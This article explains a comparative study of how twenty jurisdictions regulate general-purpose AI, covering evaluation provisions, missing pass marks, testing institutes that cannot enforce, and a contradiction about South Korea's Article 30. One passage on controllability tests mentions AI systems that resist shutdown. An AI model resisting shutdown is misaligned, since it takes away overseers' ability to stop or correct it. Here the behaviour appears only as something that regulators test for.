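Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. This left 101 statutes, guidelines, strategies and bills. They excluded the Council of Europe's AI treaty because it covers AI in general.

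The researchers then coded provisions, usually one for each section of a document, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating systems or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each evaluation provision, they recorded the kind of test, when it takes place, who performs it, whether the evaluator is independent, and what is examined. They left out periodic audit requirements if the text did not specify what the auditor should examine.

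The data contain 382 provisions and 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search found nothing. These absences cannot all mean that a jurisdiction has no rules in one of the four areas, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations.

The study also records absences so that it doesn't cover only the rules that spread. South Africa, for example, had no rules in any of the four areas, and its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April 2026. But a confirmed absence does not show whether officials considered a rule and rejected it or never thought of it.

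### Many tests, few pass marks

Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen jurisdictions. According to their text, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan have none, though their summary table credits Taiwan with some coverage. Here are the results arranged by the seven parts of a requirement:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI rely on a description or a type of output; the EU and South Korea also use training compute |
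| Object | Mostly systems in a particular use; 43 evaluation provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI and 40 to providers |
| Method | Sixteen kinds of test or check; safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions |
| Pass mark | Usually none |
| Assessor | 90 evaluation provisions allow self-assessment and 30 an independent third party; some allow both |
| Disclosure | Fewer than a quarter of risk assessment provisions require the result to go to a named authority |
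| Consequence | 6 of the 136 evaluation provisions are in binding law |

The finding about pass marks is less exact than the others. Schwab and colleagues write that the "great majority" of provisions name a kind of test but set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. They give no figure, and their published list of coding fields has none for pass marks. Still, the finding fits nearly every case outside China.

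Two tests that bear directly on severe risks are especially rare. One is the *human-uplift* test, which measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Suppose 3 of 50 volunteers can work out a step in making a toxin with only a search engine, and 15 of another 50 can do it when they also have a chatbot. The model has made the task much easier, but its score on a chemistry exam might not show this. Only two provisions mention human-uplift tests, one in the EU's code of practice and one in the British institute's description of its methods.

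*Controllability* tests check whether people can stop or override a system, including one that resists shutdown. They appear in four provisions, three in a 2026 framework that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, must use and one in India's national guidelines.

Where provisions call for an independent assessor, the idea often comes from another area of regulation. The UAE's central bank tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, which is how banks already manage other suppliers. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as regulators do in finance. Governments borrow from their own older rules, as New York City did with its audit formula, as well as from abroad.

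The disclosure figure needs careful reading because in 46 per cent of the risk assessment provisions a public authority does the assessing, and it may have nobody else to inform. The gap matters more when a company assesses its own system, because the company could find a serious danger and record it as required without telling anyone.

### Institutes that can test but not act

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, for example by requiring a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Governments set up the others, including the institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, to measure and advise.

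Of the 144 public bodies in the data, 48 per cent have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have them, and one of the four exists only in Kenya's bill. If a testing institute discovers that a chatbot reveals customers' account details, it cannot order a bank to switch the chatbot off. The banking regulator can, but it may not know how to run the test. Requiring the institute to pass its findings to the regulator would help without giving the institute new powers, but it would not help with a chatbot that no regulated company uses.

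These results describe bodies' legal powers, not how they use them. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its task, so the one body able to act may not act often.

They sort the regimes into four families, mainly by what can follow a test:

| Family | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on developers | EU | Developers of models with systemic risk must run adversarial tests, and the AI Office can fine them |
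| Government as evaluator | Japan | Procurement checklists require tests before release and again after a major model update, but only for systems sold to the government |
| Published methods | Singapore | The government offers test tools and a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models; nobody has to use them |
| Borrowed authority | UAE | The central bank's guidance is not law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence |

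Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would put them in the same family as the EU. None has passed.

The other families are not clearly failures. Schwab and colleagues discuss AI policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can do little about how companies build models and should govern how people use them. They find that most of these governments already do this, and they see it as a different design rather than a shortfall. This is a persuasive explanation for why so few rules bind developers. It does not explain the missing pass marks, because a government that buys a chatbot can demand a minimum score without authority over the company that trained it.

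### Does South Korea make developers test their models?

The paper contradicts itself about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on evaluation counts two such duties in the sample, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act.

The Korean statute supports the abstract. Article 30 is called "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of articles for the version promulgated on 20 January 2026, while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". The ministry's Korean heading for Article 30 also ends in the word for "support", *jiwon*. The article could still contain a duty, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also treats certification as something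 the act supports, and describes companies' obligations separately.

South Korea has a binding duty to assess and reduce the risks of systems that exceed its compute threshold and meet the decree's other two conditions. Schwab and colleagues count this under systemic risk. It differs from a duty to test the model, because a company might assess a risk by reviewing documents and past incidents instead.

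If Article 30 only offers support, the number of evaluation provisions in binding law stays at six, but the number that require an evaluation falls from four to three. Of those three, only the EU's applies to model developers. One of the others covers the European Commission's own assessments of certain systems, and the other covers audits of AI in Brazilian courts.

Translation may have contributed to the mistake. No one on the team had a good command of Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew, so the team used AI to translate documents in those languages, translated the results back to check them and asked outside experts about any differences. Across all languages, the language model Claude helped to extract 471 of the 587 records. A researcher checked each of these against the original document, but someone who cannot read the original easily could miss the difference between supporting certification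 and requiring it.

### Why the counts do not show copying or loss

The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. The sample is varied but not representative, so 16 out of 20 is not an estimate of the share of governments worldwide that have evaluation provisions. The definitions and severity thresholds come partly from the EU's AI Act, which is itself in the sample, so it is less surprising that the EU covers all four areas most fully.

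A long guideline with many sections produces more records than a short statute, so the number of provisions does not measure strictness either. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions.

The records also cannot show what happens in practice. The data list no binding law for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

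A second comparison, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), covers eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and assesses each one's collection of policies instead of single provisions. It has the same limits as the first, since its sample was also chosen deliberately and it also examines policy on paper.

Even perfect records of this kind would show only that rules resemble one another or that a part is missing. A part is lost only if the original had it. The drafters of a bill without a pass mark would have dropped a 90 per cent figure if they had worked from China's chatbot standard, but would have had no general figure to drop if they had worked from the EU's AI Act. The study would record the bill the same way in either case.

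One result does hint that governments borrowed selectively. Outside South Korea, governments took up the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. This fits the earlier finding that the EU's risk categories spread further than its procedures. But the result doesn't show which governments took the high-risk category from the EU and which took it from one another. The researchers recorded a link between two documents only if one named the other, so they would have missed any wording borrowed without acknowledgement.

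### What would show them

*Text-reuse analysis* can find unacknowledged borrowing. A program splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many runs two documents share. Suppose one government's rule says "the provider must test each model before release and report failures", and a later rule from another government says "the provider must test each model before release". The earlier rule has nine runs of three words. The later rule has six, all of which appear in the earlier one. The three missing runs point to the duty to report failures, which the second government left out.

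Two governments may both have copied an OECD definition, so researchers have to remove phrases from common sources before counting matches. If the second drafter had written "developer" instead of "provider", two of the six matches would have disappeared. Comparing texts across languages is harder still, because a translation program may give two differently worded originals the same English phrasing. Schwab and colleagues have collected the wording of every provision, in the original language and in English, and share it with other researchers on request. Their public data also include each document's publication date, which helps show who could have copied whom.

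Dated drafts can show whether and when part of a requirement was removed, which final texts alone cannot. If a pass mark is in the first draft but not the second, researchers can look at what happened in between, such as a company's objection or a rival government's announcement. If it was never in any draft, the drafters may not have known about it.

NYCU, a university in Taiwan, noted that South Korea's AI act resembles both the EU's AI Act and Canada's lapsed bill. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) uses the act's drafting history to explain why. The science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and it had to win over activist groups and progressive legislators who favoured strict safeguards. It modelled the act on the EU's but made it less stringent. The Canadian bill influenced the Korean term "high-impact AI".

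This makes the case for emulation in South Korea stronger than the texts alone do. Park also found that after the act passed, the ministry used its detailed rules to shift protection from the people whom AI affects to its users, who include companies that deploy it. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the bank is the user and the applicant is the affected person. A comparison of the two acts would miss this loss, so researchers also need the decrees and guidelines that follow a law.

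Interviews with drafters can help establish motives, which wording and dates do not show. The coding records only that the Chilean government's bill has not passed. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that it would probably not advance in its present form. One said the text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Both pointed out that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

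Drafters may misremember their reasons or prefer flattering ones. An official might say the country dropped an outside audit requirement because it had too few auditors, when the real reason was a company's threat to leave. Researchers can compare that account with the drafts and the company's letters. If the requirement disappeared from the drafts before the first letter arrived, the official's explanation is more credible.
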